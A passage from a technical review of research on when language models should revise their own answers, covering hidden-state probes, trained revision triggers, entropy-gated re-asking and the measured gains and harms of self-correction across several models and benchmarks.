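A model's hidden state might contain information, missing from its outputs, about whether it can correct an answer. The best evidence comes from two papers by a group at Google DeepMind. The first, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), traced the source of stated confidence in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. Gemma answered trivia questions and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "no chance" to "almost certain".

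Much of the relevant information was in the hidden state at the newline token directly after the answer. Copying this state from a low-confidence answer into a run with a high-confidence answer lowered Gemma's stated confidence, although the question and answer in the text stayed the same. The hidden state at the newline explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for the log-probabilities of the answer tokens.

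Kumaran and colleagues interpret this using a distinction from neuroscience. In a first-order account, confidence comes from the same signal that selected the answer. With greedy decoding, the chosen token scores highest on that signal at every step, so the signal cannot identify a better answer. In a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the finished answer and may rate it as wrong, much as a person can recall a name and then recognise that it is wrong.

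A low first-order signal is still a warning that the answer may be wrong. In these experiments, log-probability predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than stated confidence at 0.71. The second-order signal contains different information, but it isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Can the hidden state predict which errors the model will fix?

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the state at the newline also predicts the outcome of revision. Gemma answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions with greedy decoding, giving each a short answer, without reasoning, and a confidence level. A second prompt showed Gemma the question and its answer and asked for a yes-or-no verdict on whether the answer was correct. A third prompt added that verdict and asked for the correct answer. The researchers recorded the hidden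 state at the newline in the second prompt. This state could not depend on the request for a verdict, which came after the newline, because the model can only use earlier tokens.

Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma approved 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. It changed nearly all the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had approved. About a third of the changed answers in each group became right. Revising only the answers Gemma rejected would therefore miss many corrections, because it had approved about 330 of the 856 wrong answers it changed.

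Log-probability did not predict which wrong answers Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.481), but stated confidence did (0.737). A linear probe on the newline state did much better. The table compares this probe with a combination of behavioural signals, which are measurements of the model's output such as log-probability and stated confidence. In every row except the first, the combination also includes how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no" in its verdict. The first row comes from a separate analysis, which is why its combination scores slightly below stated confidence alone.

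| Predicted outcome | Answers | Behavioural signals | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma rejects its wrong answer | 1,764 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Gemma changes its wrong answer | 1,764 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Gemma's wrong answer becomes right | 1,764 | 0.724 | 0.751 |
| The same, changed answers only | 856 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The 0.958 is less impressive than it looks because the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, which is often wrong. The last row is the main evidence about correctability. It shows that after Gemma had changed a wrong answer, its hidden state gave some indication of whether the new answer would be right, while its behaviour gave none.

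The probe's AUROC of 0.614 on 856 answers has a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.65, so the signal is probably real but weak. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a threshold that kept 80% of the successful revisions would also keep 67% of the unsuccessful ones. It would skip about 190 unsuccessful revisions and lose about 57 successful ones. Skipping the unsuccessful revisions would save computation but leave those answers wrong, so the lost repairs would make accuracy lower than if the model revised every answer.

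In practice, a trigger would also have to work without information about which answers were wrong or which ones Gemma would change. Across all the wrong answers, the probe scores 0.751, barely better than the 0.740 that Kumaran and colleagues obtained from the strength of the verdict alone. Much of each score comes from predicting whether Gemma will change its answer, since a wrong answer that stays the same cannot become right.

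Part of the signal may also come from the wording of the question and answer. A classifier that used only word counts and text lengths predicted the correctness of the second answer with an AUROC of 0.585. If this figure covers the same 856 answers, which is unclear, the probe's AUROC is only 0.03 higher. The researchers also checked that the probe added information to an estimate, based on 20 samples, of how reliably Gemma could answer each question. That check appears to include all the answers, most of which were right and never changed, so it doesn't establish whether the probe adds information for the 856.

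Gemma may also have repaired some answers because it had more room to reason the second time. Its first answers had to be short and without reasoning, while its second answers were often longer and included some. That extra room may account for some of the 3.7-point gain, and it would have helped even if Gemma had never seen its first answer.

### Replications and interventions

Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model, improved its accuracy from 58.5% to 63.2% on 3,500 TriviaQA questions. For the 741 wrong answers it changed, the probe predicted whether the revision would succeed with an AUROC of 0.679, compared with 0.575 for the behavioural signals. Kumaran and colleagues report a higher AUROC of 0.774 in their main text, but that figure covers all of Qwen's wrong answers, including those it kept.

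The probe did best on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers analysed only the neutral cases, where Gemma changed its answers often enough to study. For wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe scored 0.862 and the behavioural signals scored 0.512. This may be weak evidence about open-ended questions, because a model that abandons one of three labels has only two left to choose from.

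Another test replaced Gemma's answers with wrong ones written by GPT-4o, and the probe predicted whether Gemma would correct them, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86. But Gemma had answered most of these questions correctly the first time. The probe may have been detecting whether Gemma could answer the question, which is easier than predicting whether it can correct its own errors.

Correctability probes did not transfer between tasks. On wrong answers that the model changed, the probe trained on TriviaQA scored 0.547 on MNLI, and the probe trained on MNLI scored 0.477 on TriviaQA. Error detection transferred better in one direction. A probe trained to predict verdicts on MNLI scored 0.934 on TriviaQA, but the reverse transfer scored only 0.587. A developer would probably need examples of successful and failed revisions from each new task.

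To find out whether Gemma uses the newline state, the researchers first replaced the input vectors of the answer tokens with averages from other questions. Gemma's sensitivity, which measures its ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, fell from 1.17 to 0.09, where 0 means no ability. Restoring the original newline state at layer 30 raised it to 0.89. Restoring the states at two later tokens had no effect, even though probes could decode the verdict from them.

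The opposite intervention, replacing only the newline state with an average, left error detection intact. Replacing both the newline state and the state at the last answer token impaired error detection more than replacing the last-token state alone, so the two positions seem to hold overlapping information. Qwen showed the same pattern. All these interventions concern error detection, and there is no equivalent evidence that either model uses the correctability signal.

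Kumaran and colleagues did not use the probe to decide which answers to revise. They had both models revise every answer and only suggested selective revision as an application. Revising every answer raised Gemma's accuracy by 3.7 points, and the statistical test reported for that gain implies that revision corrected about 310 wrong answers and made about 40 correct answers wrong. Even a perfect choice of which answers to revise would therefore have added only about 0.6 points more.

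### Training a trigger on the outcome of revision

In *Return or Revise?*, Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues (2026) trained triggers on the effect of revision and used them to choose the final answers. The revisions used external evidence, so the results don't carry over directly to intrinsic self-correction. Llama 3.1 8B first answered a question from memory, and a search system then found five Wikipedia passages. For the revision, Llama was instructed to keep its first answer unless the passages clearly supported another. The trigger acted after the search but before the revision.

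To create the labels, the researchers ran every revision and had a larger Llama model mark both the initial and the revised answer. The test set contained 25,870 questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and PopQA, of which Llama initially answered 47.4% correctly. Depending on the search method, revision corrected 18% to 26% of the wrong answers (9.3% to 13.4% of all answers) and made 6% to 7% of the correct answers wrong (3.1% to 3.3% of all answers).

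Some right answers became wrong because the retrieved passages were related to the question but did not answer it. For example, Llama correctly answered 1947 when asked when the Golden State Warriors won their first championship, then changed its answer to 2015 after it was given passages about the team's seasons from 2015 to 2018. With one of the search methods, revision made 16.5% of right answers wrong when none of the passages contained a known correct answer, compared with 2.7% when at least three did.

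In the main experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on about 135,000 questions, training each copy three times. One copy learned to predict whether the initial answer was right. The other learned to predict the paired outcome (repair, harm or no change), and its score was the probability of repair minus the probability of harm. Both received the question, the initial answer and the passages. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers. Dense search compares numerical representations of meaning, while keyword search matches words.

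| Rule | Dense search | Keyword search | Keyword search, reranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every initial answer | 47.4 | 47.4 | 47.4 |
| Revise every answer | 53.7 | 54.6 | 57.8 |
| Trigger trained on correctness | 54.2 | 55.7 | 58.5 |
| Trigger trained on paired outcome | 54.9 | 56.0 | 58.8 |
| Perfect choice | 56.7 | 58.0 | 60.8 |

The paired label was better by 0.68, 0.23 and 0.33 points, and only the first difference was statistically significant across the training runs. The trigger trained on it kept 94% to 96% of the repairs but let through 38% to 46% of the harms. It closed 36% to 41% of the gap between revising everything and choosing perfectly which answers to revise.

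At equal revision rates, the paired label led by as much as 1.4 to 3.1 points, and its lead was usually largest when the system could revise only a small share of the answers. The advantage also grows when harms count more heavily than lost repairs. With dense search, the correctness trigger let through 74% of the harms and the paired trigger 46%, while both kept nearly all the repairs. If each harm counts as two lost repairs, the difference between these triggers grows from 0.7 to about 1.5 points, even with the same thresholds.

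The possible gain also depends on how often revision harms the model's answers. With OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, revision harmed only 1.2% to 1.6% of answers, and the paired trigger gained less than 0.2 points over revising everything. With OLMo 3 7B, revision did more harm, and the trigger gained 1.2 to 2.7 points.

### Frozen states against a fine-tuned model

Kashani Motlagh and colleagues also trained ordinary probes, which are classifiers that use Llama's hidden states and leave Llama unchanged. They tried linear models, a small neural network and a method that combines the states of all the tokens. The next table shows what percentage of the gap to perfect choice each approach closed in a single training run with the paired label.

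| Search method | Best result without passages | Best frozen-state classifier with passages | Fine-tuned model with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 6.8 | 7.7 | 35.8 |
| Keyword | 12.1 | 13.5 | 41.0 |
| Keyword, reranked | 8.5 | 5.7 | 32.1 |

The passages barely helped the frozen-state classifiers but helped the fine-tuned model much more. To check that the fine-tuned model was using their content, the researchers retrained it with passages found for other questions. Its gain over revising every answer fell from 1.1–1.3 points to about 0.2. When they removed the initial answer instead, the gain was about 0.6. Most of what the fine-tuned model learned therefore concerns whether the passages answer the question.

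This test of probes isn't decisive, because the frozen-state classifiers used only the top layer and most read only the last token of the input. Kumaran and colleagues found their signal at layer 30 of 62, at the token right after the answer. However, a probe at that position cannot respond to passages that come later in the prompt, and may be of little use for predicting how Llama will respond to them.

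Prompting was less effective than any of the fine-tuned triggers. A trigger based on Llama's P(True) for its initial answer selected 85% to 93% of answers for revision and gained less than 0.1 points over revising them all.

### Why a fresh answer was the better second option

Kashani Motlagh and colleagues then gave the system another option, a fresh answer that Llama wrote from the question and the passages without seeing its initial answer. With dense search, fresh answers were 49.1% accurate when used on every question, compared with 53.7% for revisions. But a trained model reached 57.1% when it chose between the initial answer and the fresh one, and 55.0% when it chose between the initial answer and the revision. Offering the fresh answer instead of the revision also gave an advantage of about two points with the other search methods, and at least four points for OLMo.

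A second answer is most useful if it is right where the first one is wrong. Llama's revisions often repeated the initial answer, as the prompt encouraged, so they repeated many of its errors. The fresh answers corrected more of these errors but also replaced more correct answers with wrong ones. The trigger could avoid many of those losses by keeping the initial answer. Choosing between the initial and fresh answers, it reached 57.1% accuracy, slightly above the 56.7% that a perfect choice between the initial answer and the revision would have achieved, although this small difference is not reliable when a second model marks the answers. Offering the revision as a third option did not significantly help.

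*Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) examines systems in which one model revises another's draft. On multiple-choice questions, most of the improvement was consistent with a stronger model solving the problem again, and sending the question straight to that model could work better than having it revise a weak draft. In programming, even a draft with no meaningful content helped by providing structure, but the content of a weak draft could do harm. A test of revision should therefore compare it with a fresh attempt that uses the same evidence and a similar amount of computation.

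### Choosing the training label

Correctness is often nearly as good a label as the paired one, because much of the variation in a revision's effect comes from whether the initial answer was right. The paired label adds information about what the revision will do, but a trigger can use that information only if it is predictable from the input. Jitkrittum and colleagues point out that when the second model's errors are unpredictable, a rule trained on the difference in correctness reduces to one based on the first model's confidence. For Gemma, the 0.614 suggests that the outcome was only slightly predictable from the hidden state. For Llama, the passages made the outcome more predictable, but the paired label still added less than a point.

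Paired labels also provide fewer useful examples. With dense search, 1,000 marked questions would include about 474 right and 526 wrong initial answers, but only about 93 repairs and 31 harms. A probe with thousands of weights can easily overfit to 31 harms. Paired labels apply only to one revision procedure, so the developer has to run and mark the revisions again after changing the prompt, the model or the source of evidence. Correctness labels for the initial answers stay valid until those answers change.

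Zhang trained triggers to decide when a model should revise, using cases where intrinsic self-correction had repaired or harmed an answer. The triggers relied on confidence scores and other features of the initial answer, and their results varied widely. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the trigger raised it to 86.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the trigger reached 43.6%, only 0.6 points more than revising every answer. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on a set of causal-inference questions, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while the trigger left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory, because it is unclear from the surviving records whether every trigger was tested on fresh data, and there is no matching trigger trained on correctness.

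With a few hundred marked answers, a developer should probably train on correctness and use a smaller set of revisions to choose the threshold. Paired labels become worth collecting with many thousands of examples and a settled procedure, especially if harmful revisions have serious consequences or the system can make only a few revisions. In that case, it may be best to predict the correctness of the initial and revised answers separately and take the difference between the two probabilities. In a comparison by Kashani Motlagh and colleagues, this method did slightly better than predicting repair, harm or no change directly, by 0.13 points on average. It also extends easily to other options, such as a fresh answer, because each needs only its own prediction of correctness.

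## Asking for a second attempt after a finished answer

The most direct way to use an uncertainty signal is to let the model finish its answer, use the signal to score it, and ask for a second attempt if the score is bad enough.

1. The model writes an initial answer.
2. The system computes a score for it, such as token entropy or the output of a probe.
3. If the score shows less uncertainty than a threshold, the system returns the initial answer and stops.
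4. Otherwise, it sends the model a second prompt.
5. A rule decides which of the two answers the user gets.

If the system asks for a second attempt on a share q of the questions, it makes 1 + q calls per question on average instead of 2. It saves these calls only if it decides before generating the second answer. Zhang distinguishes this kind of gate from a rule that generates both answers and then picks one. Such a rule has more information to use, but it always requires both calls.

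The rule in step 5 can hide a failure in step 4. In some of Zhang's runs on GSM8K, the model had to reply with either KEEP, or CHANGE and a corrected number, and the system kept the initial answer if the change failed. Qwen2.5-32B had 664 failed changes, and its new answers had an accuracy of 0% when scored directly. With the rule in place, accuracy fell only from 37.9% to 37.1%, as if the model had reviewed its work cautiously.

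### Where to put the threshold

A developer can set a threshold in advance without marked answers from the task. They can calculate it with the break-even rule if the score is a calibrated probability and they know the repair and harm rates; otherwise, they have to guess. *Reinforcement Inference* (Sun, 2026) proposed re-asking a ten-option question if the entropy over the options exceeded 0.8 nats, about 35% of the maximum, or if the top probability fell below 0.6. For questions with K options, Sun scales the entropy threshold in proportion to the maximum, ln K. For example, 1.3 nats with ten options becomes 0.78 nats with four.

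Tuning the threshold on marked answers is safer. The developer revises every answer in a development set, sorts the answers by score, and picks the threshold above which repairs exceed harms by the most. The gain measured on this set will be too high, because the search can pick a threshold that did well partly by chance. Suppose revision repairs 20 answers out of 400 and harms another 20. Even if the score is useless and the 40 changes come in random order, the best threshold will show a net gain of about 3.5 answers on average, or 0.9 percentage points. The developer therefore needs a second set of marked answers to measure the real gain.

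An operator can also set the threshold according to how many answers they have the compute to revise. If they can revise 20%, they collect uncertainty scores from ordinary traffic, without marking the answers, and set the threshold at the 80th percentile. This controls how much compute revision uses but doesn't show whether the revisions are worthwhile. It also works badly if many answers share the threshold score, since the system must then revise all of them or none.

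### Checking, solving afresh and sampling again

The second prompt can show the model its old answer and ask it to check that answer. This suits tasks where checking is easier than solving, but seeing the old answer may bias the model toward keeping it or changing it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025) studies two opposing biases, and in some of its experiments the model could not see its first answer. The model received advice from a second model with a stated accuracy, so the feedback was external. A model that checks itself may still have both biases.

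Solving afresh means asking the model the question again without showing it the old answer, so the old answer can't influence the new one. In Kashani Motlagh and colleagues' tests with retrieved passages, a fresh answer was a better alternative than a revision when a trained trigger could choose between the alternative and the first answer. However, a model that starts over may discard a nearly correct solution.

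The third option is to draw another sample from the original prompt. If the initial answer was itself a random sample, a new one is right exactly as often on average, so replacing every answer gains nothing. Replacing only the flagged answers can gain something:

change in accuracy = q × (m − f)

Here f is the share of flagged answers that are right, and m is the model's average success rate on the same questions. Suppose a model solves certain problems half the time, and its uncertain attempts at them are right 30% of the time. Redrawing the uncertain attempts raises their accuracy from 30% to 50%, even though the model doesn't reconsider its first answers. But a score that measures only how hard a question is can't separate good attempts from bad ones, so m equals f and the gain is zero. Redrawing therefore helps only if the score ranks attempts at the same question, which Bulut distinguishes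 from ranking questions.

### Letting the model decide whether to keep its answer

In *Confidence Matters*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) combined the signal, the threshold and the choice of answer in one "If-or-Else" prompt, which instructs the model to review its answer, keep it if it is very confident, and otherwise update it. They argue that models can judge their own confidence to some extent, and that prompts which ignore this ability cause too much self-criticism. In one example, a model correctly calculates that 20 playlists, each with 300 ten-hour songs, last 60,000 hours. When instructed to find problems with its answer, it apologises and claims that the songs are not ten hours long, although the question gives that length.

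The method works through any text interface because it doesn't need probabilities. However, developers can't adjust "very confident" as they could a number, and the method can't save computation because every answer needs a second call.

Such wording may also protect right answers just by discouraging change. Yang and colleagues tested a similar prompt on Llama 3 8B, and it roughly halved both the harm rate and the repair rate. By their figures, a model that starts at 75% accuracy would gain 0.8 points with the confidence prompt and 0.5 with plain re-asking. The improvement is small, and a measured signal could in principle do better by treating different answers differently.

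### DeepSeek on 12,032 exam questions

Sun reports one of the largest gains from a measured signal. DeepSeek-v3.2 answered the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro with greedy decoding, and the system re-asked 7,347 of them (61%). The second prompt contained the question, the model's whole first output, and an instruction to discard that answer because its entropy had been high and recompute from first principles. The second answer always replaced the first.

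Re-asking only the 61% of questions selected by the gate raised accuracy from 60.72% to 84.03%. Re-asking every question gave 84.35%, so the gate avoided 39% of the second attempts but added no accuracy. Its selection was better than random, since re-asking a random 61% would probably have reached only about 75%.

Among the re-asked questions, the model corrected 2,912 of 4,216 wrong answers (69%) and spoiled 107 of 3,131 right ones (3.4%). At these rates, revising an answer helps on average if its probability of being right is below 0.95. The answers that the gate did not select for revision were 89% right, so revising them too would have added about 210 right answers at the same rates. It added about 38, evidently because the model's confident mistakes were harder to correct.

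A repair rate of 69% is surprisingly high for a model that gets no new evidence. GPT-4 Turbo, the best case in Yang and colleagues' figures above, repaired half of its mistakes on the easier MMLU. The results by subject suggest that something was wrong with the first attempts. The last column gives scores that Sun reproduces from the paper that introduced MMLU-Pro, for Llama 3 70B, an older and weaker model. All figures are percentages.

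| Subject | DeepSeek, first attempt | Re-asked | DeepSeek, final | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 14.4 | 99.5 | 74.5 | 56.9 |
| Law | 16.3 | 98.4 | 66.3 | 39.9 |
| Psychology | 40.5 | 80.1 | 83.1 | 70.2 |
| Mathematics | 57.3 | 54.6 | 92.8 | 54.0 |
| Physics | 77.3 | 38.0 | 89.0 | 49.6 |

Guessing among ten options scores about 10%, so DeepSeek's first attempts at history were little better than guesses. Yet the same model scored 91.1% on its first attempt at the four-option MMLU. History, law and psychology make up 19% of the questions but produced 40% of the net gain.

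Sun attributes the low first score to premature commitment, and tested whether the wording of the second prompt explained the gain. Used in a single pass, that wording did worse than the ordinary prompt, even though it told the model to think step by step. The wording alone therefore doesn't explain the gain, but the first score may still have been low for a reason other than premature commitment. In the full procedure, the model also had its first output to build on. If some of those outputs contained sound reasoning but no option letter that the program could read, the second attempt only had to supply the letter. Counting the unreadable or unfinished first outputs would show whether this accounts for the improvement.

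The signal may have been cruder than entropy. For DeepSeek's right answers, the average entropy and the average −log probability of the chosen option agree to six decimal places (0.844456). Entropy is always at least −log of the top probability, and the two are equal only when the probability is split evenly among some of the options. That would happen if the program counted the candidate options and gave each an equal probability.

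Sun's test of 16 threshold pairs fits this reading. The pairs produced only three revision rates: 52.80%, 61.06% and 76.31%. These are the rates one would expect if the rule re-asked questions with at least four, three or two options in play, respectively. If the entropy had been computed from a true probability distribution, raising its threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 nats should have changed at least a few of the 12,032 decisions, but it changed none. The main experiment therefore seems to have re-asked a question whenever three or more options were in play.

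The account of the thresholds is also inconsistent. Sun gives the main setting as 0.8 nats and a probability of 0.6, fixed in advance, but elsewhere gives 1.3 nats and 0.4 for the same experiment. Only the second pair fits a revision rate of 61%, because every run with a probability threshold of 0.6 re-asked 76% of questions. Sun also acknowledges that results on the same questions guided the choice. This had little effect here, since all 16 pairs scored between 83.69% and 84.34%. The ten runs that re-asked 61.06% of questions differed by up to 0.21 points, so the 0.32-point advantage of re-asking everything is close to the noise.

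The large gain did not carry over to other models.

| Model, on MMLU-Pro | Re-asked | First attempt | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 61% | 60.7% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 Reasoner | 21% | 76.0% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 58% | 76.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 81.4% | 82.6% |

On the standard MMLU, DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 0.05 percentage points, or seven questions out of 14,042. Sun suggests that the Qwen models may have seen the MMLU-Pro questions in training or had little room to improve. The signal was also weaker for Qwen3 30B, which got 73% of its flagged answers right and about 80% of the others. A simpler explanation for the contrast is that these models' first attempts worked as intended.

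### Changing course unprompted and under instruction

Reasoning models sometimes write "wait" in the middle of a solution and switch to another method. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether these switches help, and whether a second attempt forced by the system does better.

They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B by reinforcement learning on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. At each of 20 points in training, the model attempted every test problem eight times at each of four temperatures. This produced 320,000 solutions for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. GPT-4o recorded a change of course only if a solution contained both an explicit cue, such as "wait", and a real change of plan.

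The model changed course in 2.6% of the mathematics solutions. Those solutions were right 14% of the time, compared with 33% for the others. In the fifth of solutions with the highest entropy, those with a change of course were still 7.4 points less accurate, although the difference was not statistically significant in a comparison that accounted for which problem the model was solving. These results don't prove that changing course does harm, because a model may change course when its solution is already failing. But a system can't rely on the model to correct its uncertain answers unprompted.

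For the forced version, the researchers queried the model again with the same settings and added the cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers, about 23% of all wrong answers, and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones, also about 23% of the total. Accuracy rose despite the similar rates because about two-thirds of the first answers were wrong.

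An appendix splits the gain by the entropy of the first attempt, on a larger set of 464,000 pairs.

| MATH-500 answers | First attempt | Second attempt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-entropy 20% | 19.7% | 35.1% | +15.4 |
| Other 80% | 35.9% | 41.8% | +5.8 |
| All | 32.7% | 40.4% | +7.7 |

The high-entropy answers gained most, but mainly because more of them were wrong. With the same 23% repair and harm rates in both groups, the high-entropy group would gain about 14 points and the other group about 7. Entropy therefore seems to have been a rough signal of whether an answer was right, with little relation to whether a wrong one could be corrected. In the researchers' regression, entropy also had no significant relation to success on the second attempt in mathematics, after controlling for the problem and whether the first attempt was right. A smaller test with three other cues, using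 only the last checkpoint, found a strong relation, so the evidence is mixed.

A gate that revised only the top 20% would have gained about 3.1 points, compared with 7.7 for revising everything, which is 40% of the benefit for 20% of the second attempts. That makes sense for an operator on a tight budget, but not for one who mainly wants accuracy.

Plain resampling cannot explain the 8.4-point gain over all the answers, because always keeping a new sample gains nothing on average. That gain must come from the cue or from something else the second query added. Resampling could explain some of the 15.4-point gain in the high-entropy group, because some of those attempts were uncertain by bad luck, and a new sample would have brought them back towards the model's usual success rate on the same problems. A second query without the cue would measure this effect. The eight samples per problem would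 also allow a comparison with a majority vote, which is a stronger baseline than plain resampling.

The effect depended on the model and the task. Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.0 points on a small subset of the mathematics data, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 4.2. Llama's repair rate of about 22% was close to the smallest Qwen model's, but its harm rate was about 37%. On crosswords, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained only 0.45 points, with 5,380 repairs and 5,004 harms. It solved almost no Rush Hour puzzles on either attempt. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro describe the improvement under high entropy as reliable, which is too strong given Llama's loss and the weak results on the puzzles.

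### Never, always or sometimes

Zhang compared a gate with the two policies that need no signal: keeping every initial answer and revising every answer. The study covers 82 combinations of model and test, drawn from 29 open-weight models and the tests BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause. Some combinations are missing. In Corr2Cause, the model must judge whether a set of statements about correlations supports a causal claim.

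The gates used token log-probabilities, the entropy and margin between possible answers, the length of the output, and whether it contained a properly formatted answer. They did not use hidden states. One classifier predicted repairs and another predicted harms, and the most recent version of the program set the threshold by cross-validation on the training questions. The table compares the three results given earlier with two others, as percentages of correct answers.

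| Model and test | Never revise | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, BoolQ | 82.5 | 84.1 | 85.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 77.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, the revisions that the gate allowed corrected 276 wrong answers and made 106 correct answers wrong, for a gain of 5.2 points. For Qwen3-Coder, the gate blocked revisions that would have gained 27.6 points. Comparing the three policies would have prevented that loss, and Zhang's procedure for choosing one policy per setting did select "always revise" here.

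The full set of results is less dramatic than either case.

| Test | Settings where revising everything lowered accuracy | Gates that beat both simple policies | Median gain of the gate over initial answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 20 of 28 | 19 of 25 | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 10 of 28 | 5 of 28 | 0.1 points |
| Corr2Cause | 9 of 26 | 5 of 25 | 0.3 points |

Gates did best on BoolQ, where revision usually did harm and a gate could help by blocking it. Even there, a half-point difference is only about 16 questions. The policy chosen as best for each setting still scored below the initial answers in 10 of the 82 settings.

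Uncertainty may also account for only part of the benefit. Zhang tried simple thresholds on one group of inputs at a time. On GSM8K, the median gain was 0.6 points for thresholds on the answer's format and 0.1 for thresholds on confidence. On Corr2Cause the medians were 1.1 and 0.0, and on BoolQ both were 0.4. The groups cover different sets of models, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that some gates mainly learned to detect malformed answers, which a program can do without using any probabilities.

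Zhang gives further reasons to treat these numbers as exploratory. Matching records for individual questions survive for only two of the GSM8K settings, and some earlier versions of the training program searched for thresholds on the validation questions. In three settings, the gate supposedly revised every answer, yet its accuracy differs from that of always revising. Reusing test questions to pick a threshold could easily produce a gain of half a point. It is less likely to explain the 5.2-point gain on BoolQ, though that result also needs to be repeated on new questions.

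### What makes the results differ

Much of the variation probably comes from the first attempt. If a format or length limit makes the first answer worse than the model could otherwise produce, almost any second attempt will look like successful self-correction.

Zhang's GSM8K results are the clearest example of starting scores that seem too low. Qwen2.5-72B scored 40.9% on its first attempt, while Yang and colleagues measured 95.7% for it on the same test. Llama 3.1 70B started at 35.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B at 21.7%. One run with surviving records, for OLMo-3-7B, limited the output to 256 tokens and did not use the chat format the model was trained on. Other runs may have used different settings, so these may not explain every low score. Still, the 25.5-point gain of Llama 3.1 8B probably reflects recovery from a poor first attempt more than an ability to find mistakes. Reasoning models had a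 similar problem. A 1,024-token limit cut off 650 of the 1,319 first solutions by Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

A test's scores can also be misleading. On Corr2Cause, three models had the same initial score, 84.77%, most likely because each answered "no" to every question. If so, Qwen3-Coder's revised score of 83.7% is slightly worse than it would get by always answering "no". The revision prompt instructed models to correct an answer that the premises did not justify, which would push a model that answers "yes" too often towards "no". The gate may have blocked a shift towards answering "no" rather than an improvement in the model's causal reasoning.

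Stav and colleagues found that revision tended to help more when a task needed more reasoning or its answers were easier to check, a pattern that partly reflects the same handicap. They split BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, into its 23 tasks and had two strong models rate each task on both properties. Averaged over five models, the gain from revision had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the reasoning rating and 0.65 with the rating for ease of checking.

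| Task | Reasoning rating | Ease-of-checking rating | Gain from revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (logic grids) | 97 | 36 | +16.2 |
| Web of lies (who is telling the truth) | 89 | 62 | +13.4 |
| Time arithmetic | 60 | 66 | +12.7 |
| Geometric shapes | 90 | 32 | −2.1 |
| Movie recommendation | 12 | 8 | −4.3 |

The correlation with ease of checking supports the view that revision works when a model can test its own answer. The correlation with reasoning may partly reflect a difference between the prompts. For questions without answer options, the first prompt described the model as a precise short-answer engine and demanded the exact string or number requested. The revision prompt told it to go straight to the reasoning and the final answer. A logic grid is very hard to solve without writing anything down, so part of the gain on such tasks may come from letting the model write out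 its reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro gained only 1.4 points on these questions, while DeepSeek V3.1 gained 11.7. Stav and colleagues suggest that the stronger model may already correct itself before it answers.

These results also let a developer decide when to revise without using any signal from the model, by revising only on tasks where revision has improved answers before. A gate that scores individual answers needs to perform better than this rule.

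The wording of the second prompt also matters. Zhang took a fixed set of BoolQ answers from 11 models and had the models revise them under five instructions, ranging from strongly encouraging them to keep the answer to strongly encouraging them to switch. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least, and the more forceful requests to switch added more new errors than corrections. This result is consistent with Liu and colleagues' advice to use neutral wording and a temperature of zero. However, Stav and colleagues used temperature zero throughout, and revision still made some right answers wrong.

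A very high rate of changed answers can be a sign that second attempts are doing harm, but the rate alone is not enough to tell. In Stav and colleagues' version of Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues, and its score rose from 1.20 to 1.29.

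## Triggering revision while the answer is being written

A gate that checks only the finished answer can act too late, because everything a model writes after a mistake depends on that mistake. In an example from *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B had to find N, given that the first N positive odd numbers add up to 121. The model started to restate the problem, wrote "even" instead of "odd", changed the total to 110 and answered 10. When the researchers' system adjusted the model's prediction at that word, the model wrote "odd" and reached the right answer, 11.

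Revising an answer while it is being written can preserve the correct part of a solution and avoid the computation needed to finish a bad one. However, the system has to decide from a partial answer, and it also has to find where the error began. Going back too few tokens leaves the mistake in place, while going back too many discards correct work. The errors fixed must still be weighed against the errors introduced, since an interruption can spoil a solution that would have been correct.

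### Adjusting one token at a time

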